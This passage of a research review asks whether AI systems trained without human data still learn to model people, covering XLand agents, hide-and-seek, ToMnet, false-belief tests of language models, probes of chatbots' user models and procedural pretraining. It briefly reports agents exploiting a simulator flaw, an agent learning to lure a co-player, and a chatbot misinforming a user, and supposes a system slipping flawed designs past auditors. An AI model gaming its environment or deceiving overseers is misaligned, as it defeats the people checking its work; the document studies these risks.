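DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover some of the rules for itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that make objects turn into other objects when, say, a yellow sphere comes near a black cube. The generator could hide these rules from the players. AdA had several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it could experiment first and use what it had found later. It trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. On 30 new tasks written by hand, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did, without any further change to its weights. (The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.)

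AdA's performance also depended on its training distribution. It did better when trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, and a larger network benefited more from the larger pool. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand.

This is good evidence that a generated world can produce agents that adapt to new problems without human data. But all the problems involve coloured shapes in a small arena, and neither agent learned to read, write, program or do chemistry.

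### Whether the agents model one another

Agents in XLand had a reason to learn about other players, though not about people. In one hand-written task, a co-player follows the agent around, and the agent gets a reward when the follower touches a red floor. The agent at first failed to lead it there, which Stooke and colleagues attributed to a lack of theory of mind. The agent could not see the follower's goal, and it did not experiment to find out what the follower would do. After 30 minutes of extra training on this task, it reliably lured the follower onto the red floor.

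An agent that had never encountered a human, or any record of one, thus learned to manipulate another player in half an hour. It may have learned only to walk to the red floor and wait there, which would work without any idea of what the follower wanted. Researchers could test this by replacing the follower with a player that runs away and seeing whether the agent starts chasing it towards the floor instead of waiting there.

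Other behaviour in XLand is just as hard to interpret. Agents would remove a player who was holding an object they needed, whatever that player intended to do with it. In a version of the game of chicken, they were more likely to dominate less trained versions of themselves and more likely to cooperate with exact copies. They evidently reacted to how the other player behaved, but DeepMind cautions that such behaviour often looks accidental. Stooke and colleagues also examined the agents' internal activity and could read from it whether an agent was holding an object or currently earning a reward, which are facts about the agent's own situation rather than another player's plans.

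OpenAI had earlier trained agents against one another in a single game, hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. The agents earned rewards only for seeing hiders or staying unseen, not for touching the boxes, and were penalized for leaving the arena.

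At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building. The researchers expected no further strategies to emerge. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto loose boxes, which they could ride to the shelter because of a quirk in how the simulator handled movement. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

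A hider that locks away a ramp before any seeker can move is not necessarily thinking about what the seeker will do. Over millions of games, hiders that locked ramps won more often, so training would have strengthened the habit even if nothing in the network represented the seeker's plans. The researchers tested the agents' memory, navigation and building but did not report a test of whether they modelled their opponents. A test could let a hider move a ramp sometimes in view of a seeker and sometimes out of its sight, then check whether the hider expects the seeker to go to the ramp's old position only when the seeker did not see the move.

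The box-riding also shows that a system can exploit a flaw in its environment without a model of the people responsible for it. The seekers found and exploited a mistake that the simulator's programmers had overlooked, although no one had taught the seekers anything about those programmers. Keeping human models out of a system would therefore not prevent this kind of safety failure.

### A network that learns to predict other agents

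Theory of mind can arise without human data if developers train for it directly. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an observer network whose only task was to predict what other agents would do. The agents moved around small generated grids and picked up objects. Some acted at random, some planned their routes, and some were trained with reinforcement learning and could see only part of the grid.

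ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises how an agent behaved in past games, the second summarises what it has done so far in the current game, and the third uses both summaries to predict its next moves. The network's weights capture what the training agents have in common, and the summaries record what is distinctive about the agent being observed.

The simplest experiment shows what this general knowledge amounts to. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, and a number α determined how the researchers drew those probabilities. When α was small, nearly every agent had one favourite action. After an observer has seen an agent act once, the ideal estimate of the chance that it will choose the same action again is

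(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

With α = 0.01 this is 96%, and with α = 3 it is 25%. ToMnet learned to make predictions close to the ideal ones for whichever population it had trained on, so it mispredicted agents from a different population. An observer trained on artificial agents would presumably make the same sort of mistake about people, at least at first.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test, a false-belief task for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but it learned that agents with a limited view may act on beliefs that are no longer true. It learned this without being given a concept of belief, because tracking what an agent had seen made the agent's moves easier to predict.

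ToMnet may somewhat reassure Kumar and Garrabrant, since it shows that a system can model agents without having learned anything about people. But ToMnet was designed to learn about an unfamiliar agent from a few observations. A more capable system with the same ability might form a model of its users soon after it starts interacting with them. Shah raised this concern about relying on a system's ignorance. ToMnet was also trained only to predict agents, so it does not show that agents trained to win games become good at predicting each other.

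Linear probes offer a way to test whether an agent models its opponents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trains a linear probe, which computes Wh + b from a language model's internal activity h, to recover an opponent's strategy or secret card. For a hide-and-seek agent, the probe would try to recover where an opponent was about to go. The result would count as evidence of an opponent model only if the probe did better than a similar one given only the visible positions of the players and boxes. Otherwise it would face Garg's objection that a probe may simply read information off the input.

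### What rivals add to a solitary world

An agent alone in a world can learn how objects behave, how to explore, and how to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined the internals of agents that play games such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes could recover the route an agent was going to take. The planned squares tended to form a connected path, and the plan took shape over several rounds of internal computation.

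A solitary agent can thus contain a model of at least one agent, itself. Rabinowitz and colleagues mention the theory that people sometimes understand others by using their own minds to simulate them. An artificial agent that could reuse its planning in this way might begin to predict others soon after first meeting them. But a solitary world would not reward it for doing so, and it would have had no practice with agents whose aims or knowledge differ from its own.

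Adding a rival changes an agent's task, even if the physical world stays the same. A wall is an obstacle for an agent on its own, but for an agent hiding from another, it also blocks the other's view. Adding a partner changes the task too. When DeepMind trained a version of AdA on cooperative tasks, two copies learned to divide the work and pass objects to each other over a wall, and they did far better than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. However, each copy's partner behaved exactly as it did. Agents trained in generated Overcooked kitchens have cooperated with real people, which is a harder test.

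Rivals may also be what makes an agent intelligent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that few environments may lead a learning system towards general intelligence. Training on chess, Go and StarCraft produced programs that could do little else, although people once expected these games to require general intelligence. Competition among many agents might be one of the missing ingredients, because whenever one agent improves, the others face a harder problem. Several of the pressures that may have made our ancestors intelligent were also social, such as living in large groups, coordinating hunts and detecting people who broke the rules. Ngo adds that human evolution cannot show that environments leading to general intelligence are common, since only a species that had evolved such intelligence could ask how common they are.

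If Ngo is right, developers may be unable to build a generally intelligent system without giving it practice at outwitting other agents. They could still leave people out of its training, but the system would still learn to think about agents in general, which also worried Garrabrant.

The experiments give this argument only modest support. Baker and colleagues compared their hiders and seekers with agents that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved boxes a lot when the reward depended only on where the boxes were, but much less when it depended on everything they could observe. Competition led to useful behaviour without anyone specifying what was interesting. However, playing hide-and-seek gave agents only a slight advantage on three of five new tasks and none on the other two, and the researchers doubted that the game would produce further stages. AdA is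 evidence against the argument, since the version that matched the pace of human players had trained alone. Language models also had no rivals, and they became far more general than any of these agents by predicting text, but they did so by learning from people.

### Concepts that AlphaZero shares with people

AlphaZero learned chess from self-play and never saw a human game, but it seems to have acquired many of the concepts that human players use. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues calculated values for concepts such as king safety and the balance of material in a large number of chess positions. They found that a simple linear function could recover the values of many of these concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity.

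AlphaZero did not learn these concepts from people, and they are not about people. Whether a king is exposed depends on the pieces and the rules, and both humans and AlphaZero pay attention to it because a player with an exposed king is more likely to lose. A human model would contain facts about players, such as that a beginner who is about to win a queen will probably not notice that her own king is exposed. Knowledge of king safety follows from the rules of chess, so the conditional measure I(M;H|B) would not count it. Developers who found human-like concepts in a system raised in a generated world therefore could not conclude that information about people had leaked in. They would have to look for knowledge that the task alone could not have supplied.

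Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. They found chess positions that illustrated some of these concepts and gave them to four grandmasters as puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters got better at solving puzzles of the same type, while AlphaZero learned nothing about the players.

This is encouraging for anyone who worries that a system without models of humans would be impossible to understand. Overseers might be able to follow its reasoning about a task using concepts they share with it or learn from it. But grandmasters have spent their lives on chess, which has only six kinds of piece. Learning a system's concepts in a new field of engineering could be much harder.

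### Worlds and agents made from human data

People wrote XLand's rules, but newer generators learn from recordings how to produce worlds. The first version of DeepMind's Genie, in 2024, learned from unlabelled video how an environment should respond to a player, without a game engine (gen-ai.news, *Genie 4*, 2026). In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi presented the successor to Genie 3 in *Genie 4*. The new model simulates worlds in real time with sound and natural human motion, and DeepMind's Gemini models, which learned from human text among other things, can steer what happens.

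Worlds like these could be far more varied than XLand's arenas of coloured blocks, but they can also carry information about people. Suppose that a generator learns from data V and produces worlds W, and that an agent M learns only from those worlds. The limit that data sets on mutual information then applies at each stage, so for any fact H about people

I(M;H) ≤ I(W;H) ≤ I(V;H)

In XLand, V is little more than the designers' choices of tiles, objects and conditions. In Genie, V includes the training video and, if Gemini steers the world, whatever Gemini learned from, so the limit on what an agent could learn about people is much higher than in XLand. How close the agent comes to that limit depends on the scenes. An empty canyon would teach it hardly anything about people, while a crowded market could teach it how they make way for each other and what catches their attention, though probably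 not much about their opinions. Cannell's simulated societies would also let information about people through, since language models would help write them.

The agent itself can bring in even more information about people. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced a Gemini-based agent for 3D virtual worlds. Such an agent starts with a great deal of this information, and further training in a world with no trace of humanity would not remove it. DeepMind also describes SIMA 2 as a gaming companion, so its task involves people too.

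Agents built on language models start with the idea that other players have character traits. In *TriEx* (2026), language models played games against each other and reported their beliefs about the other players. Different models quickly came to similar views of how aggressive a player was, but they disagreed about how willing a player was to take risks, apparently because they understood risk differently. Altering these beliefs changed the models' decisions. An XLand agent might learn to avoid a player that keeps removing it from the game, but it would have no existing concept of aggression to apply to that player.

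A model trained on human data can still perform poorly in a generated world. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tested a small model, already trained on text and images, in environments that included simple grid worlds and Minesweeper. After one kind of reinforcement learning, the model ended 186 of 200 attempts in those two environments without giving an answer. After a method designed to make it act on its beliefs, it did so in 83 of 200. In almost all of these cases, it had not gathered the evidence it needed. AdA, which had no human data, learned to experiment because its training consisted of billions of tasks that required it.

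A language model gives people a way to say what they want. XLand's agents could remain ignorant of people partly because they received their goals as combinations of a few fixed conditions. Someone who wanted such an agent to tidy a kitchen would have to specify which objects should be near, on or out of sight of which others.

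## Tests of what text-trained models know about people

A language model can finish a sentence about what somebody thinks, whereas researchers can't ask a hide-and-seek agent where it expects its opponent to look. Researchers can therefore give a language model the stories that psychologists use to test children. They can also read and alter the model's internal activity while it answers.

### A false-belief story

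Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight language models on unfinished stories. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. David then comes home, and the text breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". Someone who has kept track of what David saw will finish the sentence with "garage", although the wine is in the fridge. In a control version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the right word is "fridge".

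The researchers did not need the models to write anything. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two words:

log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 30% and "fridge" 10%, the result is positive, which counts as correct in the false-belief version and wrong in the control. The test has 12 such scenarios, each with 16 versions. Every version mentions both places twice, in varying order, so a model can't succeed by choosing the place mentioned most often or most recently.

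In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Among 613 people who each read one story, 82.7% gave the right answer. Models' accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But seven additional models, most of them with 70 billion weights or more, scored only 58–73%. The stories come from a 2023 study and have been public since, so some models may have been trained on them, which would make these scores too high, if anything.

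Readers sometimes get David's belief wrong, so predicting their answers is different from predicting what he believes. A system that always tracked his belief perfectly would predict that every reader answers correctly, but 17% did not. The best model's probabilities explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

The models did match people in one unexpected way. Some versions of the story end with an action, such as "David goes to get the wine from the", instead of "David thinks". Both people and models were more likely to choose the original hiding place after "thinks", and the size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints at a mistake, much as "John thinks the shop is open" hints that it may be closed.

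This habit is a small piece of general knowledge about people. It doesn't follow from anything in the story, and a system trained only in a world of coloured blocks couldn't learn it. But David's belief does follow from what he saw. The models had therefore learned the habit fully and the logic only partly, whereas AlphaGo Zero mastered the logic of its game but learned less about human habits.

### Altered stories

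A language model that passes a test of reasoning about people's beliefs can fail when the story changes slightly. In one standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models, had passed the original test but often predicted that she would still expect chocolate, even though she could now see the popcorn.

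It is debatable whether this is a failure to understand people. Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a later study, which found that many such errors disappear when the story explains that the contents of a transparent bag are visible. A model that has never seen a bag may not work out that the character can see inside it. If so, the model lacks knowledge of bags and light more than knowledge of beliefs, and a generated 3D world might teach it those physical facts better than text does.

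Later models make far fewer mistakes on these tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave classic and altered stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models made only one mistake between them on the classic false-belief stories. They also solved most of the altered stories, which the researchers had written themselves so that the models could not have memorised them.

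The models still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one, the container was transparent, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit. In the other, the object lay on top of something instead of inside it. In one such story, a boy called Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Adu would see the flower as soon as he walked in, but Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that he would go to the chest.

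Reasoning helped Claude, the only model that De Haan and colleagues could test both with and without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but gives it no new ability. They used only two stories for each alteration, so their evidence is thin, and developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones.

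Longer tests, with more characters and events, are harder for models. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models still do much worse than people on these tests, but it isn't clear that the difficulty is in reasoning about beliefs. A model may instead lose track of who went where. To check this, the paper proposes giving the model a verified record of events in a formal planning language. If its errors then disappear, the test was mostly measuring how well the model keeps track of events.

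*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models which can state what someone believes do not always act accordingly. For example, a model might correctly say that its partner hasn't heard about a change of plan, then fail to mention the change.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about these results to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. A model could give the answers people give, or it could reach them by the computations people use. They compare this distinction to the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass without recognising itself, by having it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

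Different safety arguments depend on different meanings. A system could get bad designs past its auditors by predicting what they would miss, regardless of how it made the prediction. Garrabrant's argument about oversight depends on the computation itself, which overseers would have to recognise as thought about people.

### When belief tracking appears

Testing only a finished model shows little about how it came to track beliefs. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same 192 passages to copies of models that their developers had saved at intervals during training. Four of the models, from the Pythia family, were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three, from the OLMo 2 family, were trained on 4 to 5 trillion.

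All the Pythia models stayed at chance, including one with 12 billion weights. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, also did, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, late in training. Belief tracking of this kind apparently requires both a large enough network and far more text than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime.

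The two families also differ in their sources of text and in their design, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the amount of text. The saved copies of a single OLMo 2 model share a design, so they are better evidence of that effect, but they do not show which text mattered. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same network on equal amounts of text with and without stories about people.

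The scores also need careful reading, because "thinks" pushes a model towards the original hiding place whether or not the character saw the move. Rivière and colleagues report average accuracy over the whole of training, from which one can work out how often the largest OLMo 2 model chose the original place:

| Last sentence of the story | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
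|---|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% | 17.8 points |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% | 7.6 points |

A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Changing the verb made more difference (28 to 38 points) than changing what David had seen. Averages over training understate what the finished model can do, but they show how a high score on false-belief stories alone could mislead, because the model also attributed a false belief to David half of the time when he had watched the wine being moved.

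The researchers then asked about plain facts, such as where the object was at the end of the story. The model generally learned to answer these questions before it learned to track beliefs, as expected if it must track events before it can track what someone missed. Oddly, though, it could not reliably name the person who first put the object away, and tended to name the one who moved it later.

The model also made mistakes about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she moved it. Given "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage. The error was worse in stories where David was mistaken, as if the model had encoded that somebody was wrong about the wine but not who. Such a model could pass the standard test and still be useless for predicting a particular person in a group whose members know different things.

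Models do better on shorter stories. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used passages of a few words each. In one example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with 3 billion weights failed or tended to repeat the last colour, while three with 7 billion solved the task regardless of the order of events. The ability seems to emerge at about 7 billion weights for very simple cases, and at larger sizes or less completely when there is a plot to follow.

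### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of a network that solve the task. They had good reason not to rely on answers alone, because another group had written a program that searches for stories a model will get wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on the stories it found. That figure is a worst case by design, and adults also fail some altered stories, but it leaves open how models reach correct answers.

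Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. To find out what a head contributes, the researchers run the model on one story and record the head's output at the last token before the answer. They then run the model on another story and replace only that head's output with the recorded one. If the answer shifts, the head carried information that affects the answer.

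The choice of stories determines what the swap can show. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. She would look for it on Elm Avenue. In a matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches the owner move it to Elm Avenue. She would again look on Elm Avenue, but this time her belief about where the truck is would be correct.

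Suppose that a head signals "this belief is out of date". Moving its output from the first story into the second should push the model towards the truck's old location in the second story, which is Juniper Lane. That answer is wrong in both stories, so the head can't be producing the shift by carrying over the name of a street. The researchers score each head by

s = [f′(Juniper) − f′(Elm)] − [f(Juniper) − f(Elm)]

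Here f is the model's raw score for an answer before the swap and f′ is its score afterwards. If Elm Avenue led by 5 before the swap and by 3 after it, then s = −3 − (−5) = 2.

The heads with high scores were mostly in layers 29 to 35. A largely separate group, in layers 36 to 46, mattered when the researchers changed the answer. The first group apparently signals whether Alice's belief is out of date, and the second retrieves the old or the new location accordingly. When the researchers made both changes at once, adding the two sets of scores predicted each head's effect almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98).

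The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph. A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the picture. Finally, they replaced the story with short Python programs. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old contents when the program changes `a`, like Alice after she drives away. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too, like Alice when she is watching.

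The model used largely the same heads in all three tasks. Across its 1,920 heads, the scores for beliefs and for Python variables had a correlation of 0.90 with negative scores set to zero, and 0.87 on the raw scores. The correlation between beliefs and photographs was lower, at 0.76 by either measure. If the model relied on a mechanism specific to minds, one would not expect the scores for beliefs to be more closely correlated with those for Python variables than with those for photographs.

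A correlation could arise just because the same heads are active in each task, so the researchers also tested whether the signal from one task works in the others. They chose 22 of the heads and, for each task, calculated the difference between the heads' average output in out-of-date and up-to-date cases. This gave them three directions in which to push the heads' output. They tried each direction on every task and compared the results with pushes of the same size in random directions.

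| Task on which they tested the push | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Python direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each figure is a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction. The direction from Python programs had three-quarters as much effect on the model's predictions of Alice's actions as the direction from stories about beliefs. The transfer to Python was much weaker, so the three signals only partly overlap.

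Models therefore seem to track beliefs partly through a mechanism for detecting that a record no longer matches the world. This mechanism would also be useful for maps, backups and old timetables, and it might arise without any human data. For example, an algorithm can generate unlimited training programs that copy lists and then change them. In grid-world experiments by Rabinowitz and colleagues, a network trained without human data learned to predict the actions of agents with out-of-date beliefs.

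However, Qwen learned from human text, in which false-belief stories are common, and people also wrote most of the code available for training. The network could have developed this machinery on stories and then reused it for Python. Calling the machinery "general" describes what it does in the finished model, not what the model learned it from. Sahin and colleagues did not examine when it appears in training. They used only three story templates and two models, with fewer analyses of the second. They also note that they may have missed circuits that deal specifically with beliefs.

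Steele and colleagues found a similar division of labour, with a slightly different boundary between the parts. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", a model stores each colour in a general-purpose way, without marking it as a belief or a fact. When the question comes, a separate mechanism selects which colour to retrieve, and the mechanism for Anna's belief is distinct from the one for reality. The researchers compared beliefs with reality and not with photographs or programs, so this doesn't show that the mechanisms are specific to minds. They also report, from a companion study, that the same arrangement serves fictional and counterfactual statements.

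These results make it harder to enforce a ban on reasoning about people. If a network uses the same heads for Alice and for a Python list, an overseer can't tell from those heads which one it is processing. Other parts of the network must behave differently in the two cases, since it answers with a street in one and the contents of a list in the other, and a detector would have to focus on those parts.

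### What chatbots infer about their users

The stories concern invented characters, but a model can also infer traits of the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They built a display that shows users the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status the chatbot seems to attribute to them, and lets users change these attributions.

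Garg re-examined these probes and found them little better than a crude reading of the text. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes picked up more than wording, because accuracy generally rose from layer to layer. That is weak support, since later layers could also make the same wording easier for a probe to detect.

Their other experiment is better evidence. They pushed the chatbot's activity along the direction associated with an attribute and asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. Another model judged which of two replies was meant for, say, the richer user. It was right for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's status to low.

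An attribute of the user represented in the chatbot's internal activity can therefore affect its answers, and in this case it made the chatbot misinform the user. But the researchers set the attribute themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the chatbot infers it from an ordinary conversation.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 real conversations instead of role-played ones, along with 31,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They asked three newer models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, then trained probes to recover each model's answers from its internal activity. Older-style probes, trained on messages that stated the user attribute outright, scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural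 conversations scored about 0.7. These results support much of Garg's criticism, since near-perfect scores on scripted users were a poor guide to performance on real ones.

Holmov and colleagues also compressed each model's representation of the user into a short list of numbers, which they could edit and put back. In one of the models, editing an attribute changed 78% of its answers about that attribute, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. Editing an attribute also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the model's representations of, for example, gender and education partly overlap.

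None of this measures whether the models' inferences about their users are correct. Holmov and colleagues chose to study what a model infers about the user, and they had no reliable facts about the people who wrote the conversations. A model that assigned users to crude stereotypes would do just as well on their test as one whose inferences were accurate.

### Centaur

A more direct way to measure a model's knowledge of people is to have it predict what real people chose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B tuned on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments, which included gambling tasks, memory tests and games of exploration.

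The researchers kept some participants out of the training and had Centaur predict their choices one by one. Centaur did better than specialised models psychologists had designed for the task in all but one of the experiments compared. It gave the option a participant chose an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models and about 56% for the original Llama.

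Llama's result matters most here because the model had learned from general text and, without any tuning, predicted choices nearly as well as models that experts had built for each experiment. But its input included each participant's earlier choices, so it could have relied on patterns such as someone repeatedly pressing the same button. Detecting such patterns requires no prior knowledge of human nature, and a network trained only on generated sequences might do it too.

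Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised similar doubts about Centaur. They removed the instructions from some of the experiments or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well in several cases. Someone who understood the task would have changed their predictions, so Centaur apparently relied partly on patterns in the sequences of choices.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks that expose human limits. People can usually repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could repeat 256, and it produced reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. It matched people's choices in experiments like those it had trained on without sharing the limits that shape human behaviour. A language model can presumably state that people remember about seven digits, since textbooks repeat the fact, but Centaur did not act within that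 limit. The survey draws a similar distinction between stating what someone believes and acting on it.

These criticisms are serious for a scientist who wants to use Centaur as a theory of the mind or a substitute for volunteers, but they are less reassuring about safety. A system could use accurate predictions to influence people's choices even if it didn't reach those predictions in a human way, although they might be wrong in situations unlike those in its training.

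### The missing comparison

A model trained without human data would be a useful control for some of these results and unnecessary for others, especially those about knowledge of particular people. Desai and colleagues found that a model could name the people who wrote anonymous reviews. That information must have come from those people's writing, because no generated world contains it. The user-model probes are much weaker evidence of knowledge about particular people, since they mostly concern broad groups and what a model infers during a conversation.

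Text training also clearly produces some knowledge of people in general. The effect of "thinks" is a modest but clear example, because it reflects how people use the word rather than what happened in the story. Centaur is a less clear example. Researchers could test how much of Llama's success came from knowing about people by giving the same sequences of choices to a network trained only on generated sequences. If that network did nearly as well, most of Llama's apparent knowledge of people would be skill at continuing patterns.

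Text-trained models can track what a character has missed, at least in simple cases, but nobody has shown that they need human text to learn this. To draw conclusions about agents in general, researchers need a control model trained without human data. Such a model could not read the story about David, so they can't give it the same test. They could instead train a network on generated programs, check whether it develops attention heads that signal an out-of-date record, and then train both it and a new network of the same size on ordinary text.

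If the first network learned to track David's belief after much less text than the second, it would have reused general machinery it learned from the programs. A system trained without human text could then still start to model people soon after encountering them. If both networks needed trillions of tokens, as the OLMo 2 models did, keeping human text out of training would offer much stronger protection.

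## Experiments that put generated data in place of human text

Several groups have trained networks first on data generated by an algorithm and then on ordinary text. They mostly wanted to save text or speed up training, not to limit what a system learns about people, but their experiments show how much of a human-generated corpus such data can replace.

### Learning from brackets and lists

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained language models in two stages. They began with procedural data, which simple explicit algorithms produce, and then switched to ordinary text, computer code or mathematics problems. They tried ten kinds of procedural data, including these:

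| Kind of data | Example | What the network has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | Close the most recently opened bracket first |
| Crossing brackets | ( [ { ] ) } | Close every bracket, in any order |
| Sorting | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 | Put the numbers in order |
| Union | 1 2 and 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Combine two lists and drop the repeats |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | Pile up the numbers, remove the top one at each P, and list the rest from the top |
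| Rule 110 | 00010 → 00110 | Work out the next state of a row of cells |

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. If cells beyond the ends count as 0, the row 00010 becomes 00110, then 01110, then 11010. Such sequences contain almost no information about people beyond the designers' choice of algorithm.

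To find out what networks learn from the sequences, the researchers first used tiny networks with two layers. In one test, a network read 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then had to recall the value for one of them. Networks trained only on this task were right roughly 10% of the time, while those trained on balanced brackets first were right 98% of the time. Closing a bracket requires looking back for the one that opened it, which may be why the skill carried over. Training first on Rule 110 did not improve recall, but it raised accuracy at adding numbers with their digits reversed from 76% to 91%.

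The extra training might have helped only because it lengthened the training run or gave the weights a better starting range, so Jiang and colleagues ran controls. They shuffled the tokens within each procedural sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern, and recall fell back to 10%. They also shuffled the weights within each layer of networks that had finished the procedural stage. This preserved the sizes of the weights but not their arrangement, and it removed nearly all of the benefit, except in sorting, where some remained. The networks had therefore gained something from the patterns themselves.

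### How much human text remains

The researchers then trained models with 124 million weights on larger collections of ordinary data. In the additive setting, they kept the amount of ordinary data fixed and trained on procedural data first. Adding only 0.1–0.3% procedural data clearly improved the models' predictions. In the substitutive setting, they reduced the ordinary data until a model's loss (the average penalty for its predictions) only matched that of a model trained on all of it without procedural data. With the best procedural data, a model could reach that loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics data.

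For web text, the ordinary model trained on 655 million tokens. A model first trained on 2.1 million procedural tokens needed only about 360 million tokens of text to match it, so each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of text. Human text still made up more than 99% of the second model's training data. At three-quarters of a word per token, 360 million tokens would fill about 3,000 novels of 90,000 words each.

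Carrying over only part of the network saved even more text. Besides attention heads, a language model has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the feed-forward layers from the procedural stage and gave everything else new random weights, they needed 42% of the text, about 275 million tokens.

Larger models also benefited. One with 1.3 billion weights matched its ordinary counterpart after training on 82 million procedural tokens and 66% of the counterpart's 6.6 billion tokens of web text. It therefore still used about 4.4 billion tokens of human text, twelve times as many as the small model.

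### Formal languages, automata and noise

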